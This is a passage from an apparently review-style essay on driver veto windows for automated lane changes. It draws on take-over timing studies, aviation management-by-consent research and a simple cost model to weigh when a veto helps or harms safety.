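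In questionnaire studies that gave drivers a side task both with and without automation, reported workload was 0.58 standard deviations lower with automation, but studies without a side task found almost no difference. Automation may therefore feel most helpful when drivers are doing something else, which is also when a veto prompt would be most disruptive.

Individual road studies disagree even more. In *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*, eight people drove three cars with Level 2 features and rated their workload higher with the automation on. Stapel and colleagues describe a trial by Banks and Stanton (2016) in which people new to automation rated their workload at 42% in an automated prototype and 27% when driving by hand. Those drivers had to make three sideways manoeuvres and answer interview questions while driving, and the prototype had faults, so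 supervision alone may not explain the difference.

Vasta and Biondi found that drivers looked away from the road more with Level 2 automation, by about half a standard deviation. This strengthens the case for a prompt that brings their eyes back, but makes it harder to argue that the prompt adds almost no workload, because a driver who has been looking at a phone has to go through all seven steps, regardless of the manual's instructions about supervising.

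### After the first few weeks

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, and workload may change as people get used to a system. The Tesla owners felt much less burdened by supervision than the newcomers, even though their response times suggested that supervising still took attention. Using a veto might become easier in the same way. Finding out would take a longer study, like that of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), which followed drivers over several weeks of Level 2 use to see how familiarity affected their workload and attentiveness.

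Workload scores in such a study could fall for two different reasons. With practice, one driver might learn to check the gap and the mirror in a second or two and return easily to the email. Another might stop looking up when the chime sounds. Both would report that the veto had become less work, and researchers could tell them apart only by recording where each driver looked.

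## How long does the veto window need to be?

A veto window must be long enough for the driver to understand the traffic, judge the car's plan and press the button. If it is too long, a gap that looked safe may close before the car moves. For a driver who needs D seconds and a plan that stays sound for H seconds, a window of W seconds works only if D ≤ W ≤ H, so no window works when D is greater than H.

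Nobody seems to have compared different lengths of veto window for a manoeuvre. Drivers in Tsukuba complained that six seconds was too short, but they never tried eight or ten. The nearest evidence, from take-over requests and laboratory tests of how quickly people make sense of traffic, suggests that six seconds is close to the minimum for a driver who has just looked up.

### From the chime to the button

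In a 2013 simulator experiment on take-over requests, Gold and colleagues timed the first few steps between noticing the chime and pressing the button (summarised in Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*). On average, drivers looked away from their task after 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds. A typical driver with a six-second veto window would therefore use half of it before seeing what was coming from behind.

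It takes longer to build situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. To find out how fast people build it, Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars. The clips lasted between 1 and 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the cars on a view from above and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster or at the same speed.

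| What participants had to reproduce | When longer clips stopped helping reliably |
| --- | --- |
| How far to the left or right each car was | 3 seconds |
| The number of cars | 7 seconds |
| The cars' positions overall | 12 seconds |
| The cars' relative speeds | Still improving at 20 seconds |

This order is awkward for a veto over a lane change. A driver soon knows that there is a car in the next lane, but the decision depends on how fast it is approaching. The 20-second figure probably exaggerates the difficulty, though. The other cars in the clips differed from the participant's by at most 9 km/h, and a car closing at 40 km/h should be much easier to spot. Participants also had to remember every car, including those irrelevant to a lane change. On the other hand, they were already watching the screen and did not have to turn away from another task, such as reading email.

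Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over!*, tested a decision closer to the one a driver faces. Thirty-two people watched similar clips, some of which ended with a stationary car straight ahead, and then chose whether to steer left, steer right, brake or do nothing. They chose badly after one-second clips. After clips of three to nine seconds, they chose correctly about 95% of the time when there was no hazard and 75–80% of the time when there was one.

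Participants didn't need a complete picture of the scene to choose well. When a car blocked the left lane and participants correctly steered right, 31% of them left that car out when they reconstructed the scene. Extra viewing time didn't help much with the hazards. Lu and colleagues think this was because the cars blocking an escape route became apparent only near the end. A longer veto window would also help little if a relevant hazard, such as a motorcycle, appeared only in its last second.

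Participants took 2.06 seconds on average to choose after a clip ended. Adding half a second to look up and three seconds to watch the traffic gives about 5.6 seconds, which just fits into a six-second window. This is a rough sum of averages, so many drivers would need longer. A practised driver might be quicker, because a veto offers only two options and people can start deciding while they are still looking.

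Drivers seem to need more time to notice less obvious hazards. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016), drivers resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard could emerge. Lu and colleagues (2017) report that drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

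### A quick refusal and an informed one

A driver who simply dislikes the idea of moving over can refuse within a second or two. An informed refusal takes the whole sequence.

If a veto keeps the car safely in its lane, a driver who is unsure can sensibly veto first and look afterwards. A three-second window might be long enough for that, but it would produce more needless vetoes and would not help a driver who wants to stop only bad lane changes. A designer therefore has to decide whether drivers should have time to judge a lane change before vetoing it, and then choose the window's length.

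The average button-press time in an experiment would make the veto window look more generous than it was, because it would exclude drivers who were still studying the mirror when the countdown ended. Timing the presses therefore would not settle how long the window needs to be.

### Why take-over times are only a rough guide

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to steer, brake or press a button after a take-over request or a hazard. The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

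Drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer to respond to a takeover request. Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment responded a second faster the next time. In a handful of studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster when the request included a sound than when it was only visual. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how quickly drivers can respond from how quickly they choose to. Someone in no hurry may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking over. A short average may therefore show only that the situation was urgent, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and the reported averages leave out people who never responded.

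A lane change to avoid a queue isn't urgent, so non-emergency take-overs are a better comparison. In *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017), a computer voice asked drivers to "please resume control". EE World Online reports that drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's research on non-critical take-overs needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. The two researchers cautioned against designing ordinary handovers around data from emergencies.

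The spread of drivers' response times matters more than the average in setting the length of the veto window. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading needed 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, as response times often do, about one in six would have needed more than six seconds just to take over.

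A veto is easier than a take-over in that the driver doesn't have to steer. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which moving the arms from another task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the take-over request. A button under the thumb, or a spoken "no", would avoid much of the time spent moving the arms.

Deciding whether to use a veto is harder than judging how to respond to a take-over request. A driver who gets a take-over request knows that the car needs help and can work out the details while driving, whereas a driver with a veto has to decide whether anything is wrong before the countdown ends. The first movement of the wheel is also a poor measure of how much the driver has understood. *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, cites road research in which drivers' attention to the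 road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to normal.

Their own study put eight professional driving assessors in a car that seemed to drive itself but was driven by a hidden human. The assessors wanted to check their surroundings at once and to know the cause of each take-over request. A message that gives the reason, such as "Changing lane: slow traffic ahead", might therefore save a driver some searching compared with "Changing lane" alone. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite evidence that people respond faster on real roads than in simulators and get faster over several rides, so the laboratory times may somewhat overstate how long experienced users need.

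The studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. For a veto, about 8 to 12 seconds seems a reasonable starting point for a distracted driver, with less for one already watching the road. That range is a guess from related research, and traffic may not allow that much time.

### How far the traffic moves

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 217 metres in six seconds and 361 metres in ten. These distances matter when the car is approaching something stationary, such as an exit or a stopped vehicle. When it is approaching moving traffic, the difference in speed matters more.

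| Situation | Distance closed in 6 seconds | Distance closed in 10 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A car at 130 km/h approaches an exit | 217 m | 361 m |
| A car at 130 km/h catches up with a lorry at 80 km/h | 83 m | 139 m |
| Traffic at 60 km/h catches up with a car at 20 km/h | 67 m | 111 m |

The last row describes the Tsukuba experiment. A vehicle 67 metres behind in the faster lane would draw level just as the six-second countdown ended. If vehicles in that lane were ten seconds apart, or about 167 metres, one would pass the slow automated car every 15 seconds. A vehicle would then pass during 40% of six-second countdowns started at random moments, and during 67% of ten-second ones.

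The automated car also needs room to speed up. If it moves over at 20 km/h and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, a vehicle that holds 60 km/h behind it will gain another 31 metres. That vehicle has to be at least 98 metres back when the countdown begins, a distance few drivers are used to estimating in a mirror, and further back to leave a safe gap once the car has sped up.

A car that predicts traffic well could start the countdown early so that it ends just after another vehicle has passed. But a driver who looked in the mirror would see that vehicle closing fast and might cancel a sound plan, so the car would have to announce that it was going to let the vehicle pass first. It is more dangerous for the driver to miss a reason to cancel, which could happen if the mirror is clear at first glance, the driver goes back to the email, and a fast vehicle arrives before the car moves.

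### Ways round a fixed window

The simplest way to give drivers more time is to warn them earlier. Tan and Zhang, in *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers’ Situation Awareness*, point out that a car can schedule a take-over request for a motorway exit in advance. It can do the same with a veto over taking the exit, because the exit's location is fixed. A gap in traffic may not exist a minute beforehand, so the car could announce early that it plans to overtake and offer the veto once it has found a gap. Drivers who are warned very early, however, may see nothing that calls for action and treat the warning as a false alarm.

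Adaptive timing would change the window to suit the driver and the road. For take-overs, Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. In the studies they used, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended warnings left another 6 seconds on average. For a veto, the system would instead have to predict how long the driver needs to judge the vehicle's action, which is harder to measure than the time it takes to reach the wheel. *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* proposes counting eye fixations per second to monitor awareness as it develops. This could show that a driver was scanning the road, but not that they had noticed a particular hazard, such as a motorcycle.

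In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) studied what take-over requests should adapt to. In one simulator experiment, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over, in quiet countryside or a busy town, after one of two distracting tasks. The length of the warning did not reliably affect workload measured from brain activity, or how much drivers looked at the mirrors, speedometer and road signs, but their own workload ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire did vary with it.

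In the other experiment, 29 people had seven seconds before a collision, and the warning appeared either on the windscreen or on a tablet beside the wheel. They missed 3 warnings on the windscreen and 15 on the tablet. The 14 participants who spent more time looking at the road missed 4 warnings between them, while the other 15 missed 14.

Gomaa and colleagues recommend longer warnings on the windscreen for harmless events in complex surroundings, and shorter warnings on the lower display for dangerous events in simple ones. The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with their display results, because the windscreen warning gave its clearest gain in speed, about 0.75 seconds, in the simpler surroundings. The experiments compared fixed settings and did not test a car that adapted to its driver, so the benefits of adapting are still a prediction.

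A car with a camera on the driver could also keep the six-second window but start the countdown only when the driver looks up. If the driver never looked up, the car would stay in its lane. It would then not treat a sleeping driver's silence as consent, but it would miss some good gaps in traffic.

A pause button would help a driver who has noticed the announcement but can't decide. The car would hold its lane and announce a new plan later, perhaps for a different gap. A driver who missed the chime would gain nothing, and a second button could lead to mistakes under time pressure.

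Re-checking the road just before moving deals with the other limit. The car would confirm that the lane was still clear and otherwise wait. Muslim and colleagues' published procedure for the Tsukuba car doesn't list such a check. Any real car should re-check, but this can't replace the veto, because a radar that missed a motorcycle at the start may miss it again. If the car waits for another gap, it should announce the lane change again, because the driver agreed to the first gap and may not have seen the second.

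Letting the driver cancel midway would extend the veto beyond the start of the manoeuvre. This is easy while the car is only indicating. Once it has crossed the line, another vehicle may have filled the space it left, and the driver behind may already have braked to make room. The car would then have to check whether it could safely go back, and it might have to refuse. It would need to show the driver clearly when they could no longer cancel.

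### Emergencies

Suppose a car at 130 km/h detects a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 82 metres to stop, so it can wait at most 3.3 seconds before braking. During a six-second countdown it would travel 217 metres, so it would reach the lorry before the countdown ended. The driver needs about 5.6 seconds to make an informed decision, so no veto window can work in this situation.

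In an emergency, a short veto window is worse than none, because the driver has time to refuse but may not have time to look first. Cancelling an optional lane change without looking usually leaves the car somewhere safe, but cancelling emergency braking without looking leaves it heading for the obstacle. An emergency action therefore has to start at once. A driver who sees that the car has mistaken a shadow under a bridge for a lorry may still want to override the braking, but the car can't delay braking to give the driver time to decide.

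If the car detected the lorry earlier, at 400 metres, it could wait 8.8 seconds before braking hard. That leaves room for a six-second veto over whether to change lane or slow down behind the lorry. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles to give drivers enough time to take over. The same equipment would also let drivers veto some manoeuvres that would otherwise be emergencies.

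## Do people stop the right actions?

Even if drivers have enough time, a veto makes a car safer only when they use it on the right manoeuvres. They can make two kinds of mistake: a missed error, where they allow a wrong action they could have stopped, and a needless veto, where they stop a sound one. A missed error might end in a collision, whereas a needless veto of an overtaking manoeuvre usually means a few more minutes behind a lorry.

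The veto is useful only if the driver can tell wrong plans from right ones. A driver who decides whether to veto by tossing a coin at every countdown will stop half of the wrong lane changes, but also half of the right ones. A car that changed lanes half as often, with no veto, would give the same result. How well the driver needs to tell them apart depends on how often the car is wrong and how serious each mistake is.

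No experiment seems to have measured both how often drivers with a timed veto stop safe manoeuvres and how often they allow unsafe ones. In Tsukuba, 15 of 40 drivers stopped the lane change, but the researchers did not report which of the lane changes would have been unsafe. The nearest evidence comes from pilots, people supervising simulated drones, and drivers who could override a car but had no timed veto.

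### Pilots and informed consent

Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, described aviation's two arrangements in 1991. Under management by consent, pilots set the automation's goals and it works on its own, but it needs their approval before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the automation does everything the flight requires unless the pilot objects. Management by exception is broader than a veto window, because the pilot may have no deadline and may object after an action has begun.

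Billings thought consent was attractive because it kept pilots involved and aware of what the automation was about to do. But he insisted that consent be informed, and worried that it would become perfunctory. He also expected pilots to resent and work around any task whose only purpose was to check that they were still there.

Olson and Sarter (2000) surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies* and found that they strongly preferred management by consent to management by exception and full automation. The reason they gave most often was control. Their preferences shifted towards management by exception when they were short of time, had a high workload or were doing a less critical task. This shift is sensible for less critical tasks, but it is awkward for designers when pilots are rushed or busy, because those pilots are also poorly placed to notice a reason to object.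 Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% had at some time been surprised by the automation, which may be why so many wanted to approve its actions first.

People may want to approve an automated system's actions without being good at it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). The pilots had to decide whether to let the automation carry out its proposed actions. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made them refuse or step in.

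The conflicts were of two main types, defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the job in an unexpected or undesirable way.

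Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing more than the pilot expects. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the descent, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. If the aircraft is only switching to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects it to meet those restrictions.

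In the experiment, pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, most of all when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

Olson adds that pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the readings that would confirm their expectations instead of scanning all the instruments. For example, a pilot who has just changed the runway will check the runway. Drivers could make the same mistake with a veto. If the car announces a lane change, the driver will probably look at the next lane and may not consider that the car also plans to speed up by 30 km/h after changing lanes.

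People can also miss an error when they look in the right place. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error. The page was full of similar-looking numbers.

Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study in which one version of the automation loaded clearances into the flight computer by itself. Pilots using it knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice when a clearance to "descend" gave an altitude above their own, and when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some started looking for a fault in the autopilot. Typing in the clearance had apparently helped pilots keep track of their altitude. A driver whose car plans its own lane changes loses similar practice, because the driver doesn't have to look for a gap before the car announces the change.

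Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots were worse at detecting conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, and also when they had low trust in the automation. The first result makes sense because a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The second is surprising, since distrust might be expected to make pilots check more carefully. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation had used it less and were worse at predicting it. Whatever the reason, drivers who distrust an automated vehicle may not use a veto well.

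This dissertation, the 1999 conference paper and the 2001 article very probably draw on the same experiment, so they don't independently confirm one another.

### When to object

Management by exception adds the problem of when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods worked through a proposed system with air traffic controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers. Aircraft would have more freedom to choose their flight paths, and controllers would deal only with exceptions. Controllers would have little evidence of a problem early on, but waiting for better evidence would leave them less time to fix it.

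A veto window gives the driver a deadline, but the driver may still not have enough evidence to decide by then. Four seconds into the countdown, for example, a van in the next lane may seem to be approaching slightly too fast, but the driver may be unsure of its speed. Drivers who cancel whenever they are unsure will often be wrong to do so, while those who wait will make fewer needless vetoes but will occasionally act too late.

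### Supervising several drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in a task where people used several simulated aircraft to find targets. They also varied how reliable the automation's advice was. People performed clearly better under management by consent than under either of the other two.

This counts against a veto, because management by exception is the closest of the three arrangements to a veto window. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Teammates Instead of Tools* that the middle level does best because manual control leaves the operator with all the work, while a system that people only need to override lets them lose track of what is happening until it is too late. A driver may find it easier to keep track, though, with only one car to watch, whereas an operator with several aircraft can miss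 a deadline for one by attending to another.

The word "veto" can also mislead in this field. Rebensky and colleagues had 41 people work with four simulated drones that photographed soldiers and other objects. In the "veto" condition, a drone labelled each object as friendly, enemy or neutral, and the person could change the label afterwards, which is level 7 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, not level 6. Correcting a label later may do no harm if nobody has acted on it, but a driver can't correct a lane change that has already ended in a collision.

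### Why drivers might do better or worse than pilots

Airline pilots train on each type of aircraft and have to show that they can fly it without much of the automation. They usually work in pairs and follow set procedures. A driver may have had no training beyond a few screens in the car's menu, and may be alone, tired or distracted. If professionals under time pressure approve things they should refuse, drivers seem unlikely to do much better.

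The pilots, however, had a harder job than drivers do. They had to compare a clearance with the aircraft's altitude, the planned route and the behavior of a complicated flight computer, and much of the information was on screens they had to find. A driver can often see what is wrong with a lane change by looking in the mirror. The aviation results are therefore more useful for explaining how a check can fail than for predicting how many drivers will overlook a motorcycle.

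The pilots missed errors because they approved actions without noticing the conflict. With a veto, the vehicle acts unless the driver objects, so drivers would also miss errors because they never looked up.

### Drivers who could take over

In *Do you trust me?*, Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) tested whether drivers would interrupt a car that was doing the right thing. The 36 participants first spent about two hours on public roads switching between manual driving and two levels of automation. A researcher in the back seat steered whenever the car seemed to be driving itself. Participants knew this person had a second set of controls, but the team told them they were still the primary driver.

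The test came at the end, on a closed track in Virginia, with the car in Level 3 mode. It was following another vehicle at about 72 km/h when that vehicle moved aside or braked, and a cardboard box appeared in the road. The test car then braked to a stop or steered round the box, firmly but with much less force than in an emergency stop. The car did not announce the manoeuvre or offer a veto, so participants could intervene only by overriding it.

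Of the 34 people with usable video recordings, 2 took over, one during the braking and one during the swerve. Both pressed the brake pedal, 3.0 and 2.31 seconds after the manoeuvre began, and both stayed safe. Eleven people reached for the wheel or the brake. The training had emphasised the brake pedal, and nobody reached for the cancel button on the steering wheel. Drivers might not use a veto button either if they fall back on the control they know best.

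Both interventions were needless, since the car would have avoided the box anyway. Two interventions among 34 people is a rate of 6%, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 20%. Britten and colleagues take the low number as a sign that most drivers trusted the car. But they didn't ask about trust, and the person in the back seat may have reassured the drivers. Drivers may also fail to intervene because they are too surprised to act.

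The experiment included no wrong manoeuvres, so it can't show how many drivers would have stopped one. A low rate of needless interventions wouldn't show that drivers catch errors, because a driver who never intervenes would have a rate of zero and miss every error.

Drivers intervene much more often in other situations. Britten and colleagues cite a simulator study in which between 15.7% and 25.5% of drivers interrupted hard automatic braking after another vehicle cut in, sometimes causing a collision. In another, more than half intervened while the car was manoeuvring to reach a safe state. A needless override can therefore have much worse consequences than a delay. Needlessly vetoing an optional lane change is usually safer, because the car hasn't started to move over.

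In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) studied missed errors. They analysed data from 76 people who each supervised an apparently automated car for 30 minutes on a Swedish test track, following a lead vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The researchers had told participants that the car couldn't handle some objects in the lane and to step in when necessary. Participants who looked away too much received reminders.

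Then the lead vehicle pulled out of the lane, revealing either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag about 60 metres ahead, three seconds away. The object had also been briefly visible from about 206 metres. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning. Fifty-five drivers avoided the object and 21 (28%) hit it.

Nearly everyone was looking at the road for the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never started to steer. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel throughout made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who were required to hold it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were not.

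Drivers' expectations of the car mattered more. All 21 drivers who crashed reported high trust in its ability to handle the object. Of those who avoided the object, 25 reported high trust and 26 reported low trust. Participants gave these ratings after the event, so some who had done nothing may have been explaining their inaction. But an earlier analysis of the same experiments, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, found that 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act, even though the researchers had told them otherwise.

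This suggests that a veto may not work well if it relies on drivers to notice what the car has missed. A driver may see a motorcycle in the mirror during the countdown and assume that the car has detected it too. An announcement might help by showing that the car is about to move into the motorcycle's path. It couldn't have helped the Swedish drivers in the same way, because their car hadn't detected the object and had nothing to announce.

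Both track studies tested overrides, not vetoes. Their combined results don't establish that drivers stop 72% of wrong actions and only 6% of sound ones, because one group was supervising the car and the other was free to look away. The error also involved a large object in the road ahead, and a bad lane change can be much harder to see.

### The value of a veto

A simple model shows how these rates and costs fit together. For each action the car proposes, the average net value of offering a veto is

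p·h·E − (1 − p)·f·V − w

The terms are:

- p: the chance that the car's plan is wrong
- h: the chance that the driver stops a wrong plan
- f: the chance that the driver stops a sound plan
- E: the cost of a wrong action that goes ahead
- V: the cost of a needless veto
- w: the cost of the driver's attention each time the car offers a veto

The value of a veto depends on the harm that the driver prevents, the problems that needless vetoes cause, and the effort of checking, which is required whether or not anything is wrong. We measure this value against a car that makes the same manoeuvres without offering a veto.

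As an example with invented values, suppose that drivers stop half of the wrong plans (h = 0.5) and a fifth of the sound ones (f = 0.2). Suppose also that a wrong action is 100 times as bad as a needless veto (E = 100, V = 1), and that each check is a tenth as bad as a needless veto (w = 0.1).

| Average per proposed action | 1 plan in 100 is wrong | 1 plan in 1,000 is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
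| Harm prevented | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Cost of needless vetoes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cost of attention | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Net value of the veto | +0.20 | −0.25 |

The veto is useful in the first car but harmful in the second, even though the same drivers behave the same way in both. Its value is zero when p is about 0.006, or one wrong plan in 167. In a more reliable car than that, the veto does more harm than good.

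If we leave out the burden on drivers' attention, the veto is worthwhile only when h/f is greater than (1 − p)V/(pE). If one plan in 1,000 is wrong, drivers have to be about ten times as likely to stop a wrong plan as a sound one. The drivers in the invented example are only two and a half times as likely.

The car could also stay in its lane whenever it has doubts, and sometimes this is better than offering a veto. Suppose a sound lane change is worth 1 to the driver, so a needless veto loses 1. If one plan in 100 is wrong, the average lane change is worth slightly less than nothing, and a car without a veto would do better never to change lane. With these invented values, offering a veto is the best choice only if the chance of a wrong plan is between about 1 in 167 and 1 in 73. Below that range, the car should go ahead without a veto, and above it, the car should stay in its lane.

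These limits depend heavily on the invented values. The most questionable is probably E, the harm done by a wrong action. A fatal crash is far more than 100 times as bad as a minute behind a lorry, but most bad lane changes only make somebody else brake. If E were 10,000 instead of 100, the veto would break even at about one wrong plan in 17,000. With E at 100 and the rates from the two track studies used for h and f, it would break even at about one in 450. That last figure probably overstates the case for a veto over lane changes, for the reasons given above.

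The model also makes no distinction between drivers and holds h and f fixed, although both depend on what the driver can see. In Woide and colleagues' fog experiment, participants who could barely see ahead had good reason to veto, even if their vetoes look needless to someone who knows that the simulated radar worked. Letting drivers check what the car has detected could reduce f without making them less careful.

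### When errors become rare

In the table, the driver catches half of the wrong plans in both cars. In practice, a driver may well catch a smaller share in the more reliable car, because longer runs of harmless countdowns encourage complacency.

*Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) provides some evidence from driving. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated suburb in a car with automatic emergency braking, which they had to monitor for failures. The braking worked perfectly for some drivers, missed threats for others, and gave false alarms for the rest. Drivers with the less sensitive braking were more vigilant and handled a potentially fatal failure better. Drivers did worse when the car had more autonomy, whatever kind of mistake it tended to make.

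The experiment didn't involve a veto, and it varied more than how often errors occurred, because drivers also learn different things from missed threats and false alarms. But its results fit the idea that people watch a machine more closely after it has failed. Designers wouldn't deliberately make a car less reliable on real roads to keep drivers alert.

Suppose an update halves the number of wrong plans, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, and drivers become complacent and stop only 30% of them instead of 50%. The harm from missed errors, p(1 − h)E, falls from 0.50 to 0.35 per lane change. It would have fallen to 0.25 if drivers had stayed as alert. The update still makes the car safer, but complacency prevents 40% of the possible reduction in harm.

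The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Engineers are likely to fix the common and obvious mistakes first, which leaves unusual ones, such as misjudging a fast motorcycle in heavy spray. The driver may have just as much trouble seeing the motorcycle. But some rare errors could be easy for people to spot. A driver may understand at once that a police officer is waving traffic out of a lane, while the car detects only a pedestrian at the roadside.

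Drivers who completely ignore the countdowns stop nothing and spend no attention on them, so h, f and w are all zero, and the veto neither helps nor harms them. Under the invented figures, with one wrong plan in 1,000, ignoring the veto is therefore better than using it conscientiously. Nagging drivers to check every lane change could make things worse.

### Asking less often

The car could offer a veto only when its plan is uncertain, perhaps because rain is interfering with a sensor or a vehicle behind is changing speed, rather than for every manoeuvre. This would raise the share of prompts that concern a wrong plan.

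Suppose the car plans 10,000 lane changes, of which 10 are wrong. It could prompt the driver every time, or only for the 500 plans it is least sure about. If those 500 include 5 of the 10 wrong plans, and everything else is as before, the results are:

| | Veto offered every time | Veto offered for 500 doubtful plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong plans that drivers stop | 5 | 2.5 |
| Sound plans that drivers stop | 1,998 | 99 |
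| Total cost of attention | 1,000 | 50 |
| Net value | −2,498 | +101 |

Drivers stop fewer wrong plans with the selective veto, because it gives them no chance to stop five of them. But they also make about 1,900 fewer needless vetoes and are interrupted 9,500 fewer times. Drivers who hear the chime only occasionally might also take it more seriously and stop more than half of the wrong plans.

This works only if the car reasonably often rates its wrong plans as doubtful. In the example, the 500 doubtful plans must include at least three of the ten wrong ones for the veto to break even. A radar that misses a motorcycle altogether may report a clear lane with complete confidence, and the driver would get no prompt when looking would help most. Drivers who learn that the car prompts them about doubtful plans may also conclude that they don't need to look without a prompt, which would be dangerous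 at Level 2, where the driver has to supervise everything.

The pilots had most trouble when the automation did more than they expected, so an announcement should mention anything the driver wouldn't assume from the words "changing lane", such as crossing two lanes or accelerating hard. It could also give the source of the doubt, as in "Changing lane, poor view behind", so that the driver knows to look in the mirror. Naming the doubt might encourage needless vetoes, but even if drivers stopped 40% of the sound plans instead of 20%, the selective veto's net value would still be slightly above zero.

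Another way to choose the prompts is to ask about things the driver knows better than the car. Suppose the car plans to leave the motorway to avoid a queue, and one time in ten the driver has a reason to stay on, such as picking up a friend at the next exit. An unwanted detour counts as a loss of 5, and drivers stop 90% of the detours they don't want and only 2% of those they do. With V and w as before, the veto is worth about +0.33 per prompt, more than for lane changes in either case. Little safety is at stake, but drivers can decide from knowing where they are going, without having to judge the speed of a motorcycle.

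## What other ways are there to keep a driver in the loop?

A veto over leaving the motorway can be worthwhile because the driver has information about the journey that the car lacks. Besides vetoing an action during a countdown, drivers can use that information by choosing manoeuvres for the car to carry out, steering together with it, or answering its questions about the road. With a driverless taxi, the person who answers may be in an office in another city. The experiments on these arrangements did not test a timed veto, but some show where a veto would be a poor choice.

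### Deciding, supervising and informing

"Human-in-the-loop" means that a person takes some part in what an automated system does, but the person's role can vary a lot. Suppose a car comes to traffic cones in its lane. A person could make the decision and tell the car to move over. A person could instead supervise, watching what the car does and stepping in if it chooses badly. Or a person could only supply information, confirming that the cones close the lane and letting the car work out the rest. With a veto window, the driver supervises the car's plans.

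Specialists disagree about what "the loop" is, as Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) found when they tried to define it for *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*. Their definition depends on whether the driver physically controls the car and whether they monitor the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, one who only monitors is "on the loop", and one who isn't monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. By this definition, a veto button doesn't put anyone in the loop. If the car chimes before a lane change, a driver who looks up from an email to check it is on the loop for a few seconds, while one who ignores the chime stays out of the loop.

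Merat and colleagues also describe driving as three nested control loops. Steering and braking happen moment to moment, manoeuvres such as lane changes take seconds to minutes, and finding a route takes minutes to hours. A veto over a lane change belongs to the middle loop. A driver can also take part in the other two, by holding the wheel or choosing the destination.

### Choosing the manoeuvre

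With manoeuvre control, the car waits for the driver to choose an action. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* describes one version, Conduct-by-Wire, in which the driver delegates manoeuvres to the car through a specialised interface. Drivers can also delegate manoeuvres with an ordinary indicator lever.

Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018) tested automated lane changes that drivers start with the indicator lever, in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing*. Twenty-nine people drove on a simulated three-lane motorway in a moving simulator in Leeds. A slower vehicle pulled out about 180 metres ahead of them 12 times per drive, and they had to overtake it. Each person did three drives, in an order that varied between people. In one, they did all the driving. In another, the car drove itself, but they had to take back control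 to overtake and then switch the automation on again. In the other, they moved the indicator lever and the car changed lane for them, although they still had to monitor the road.

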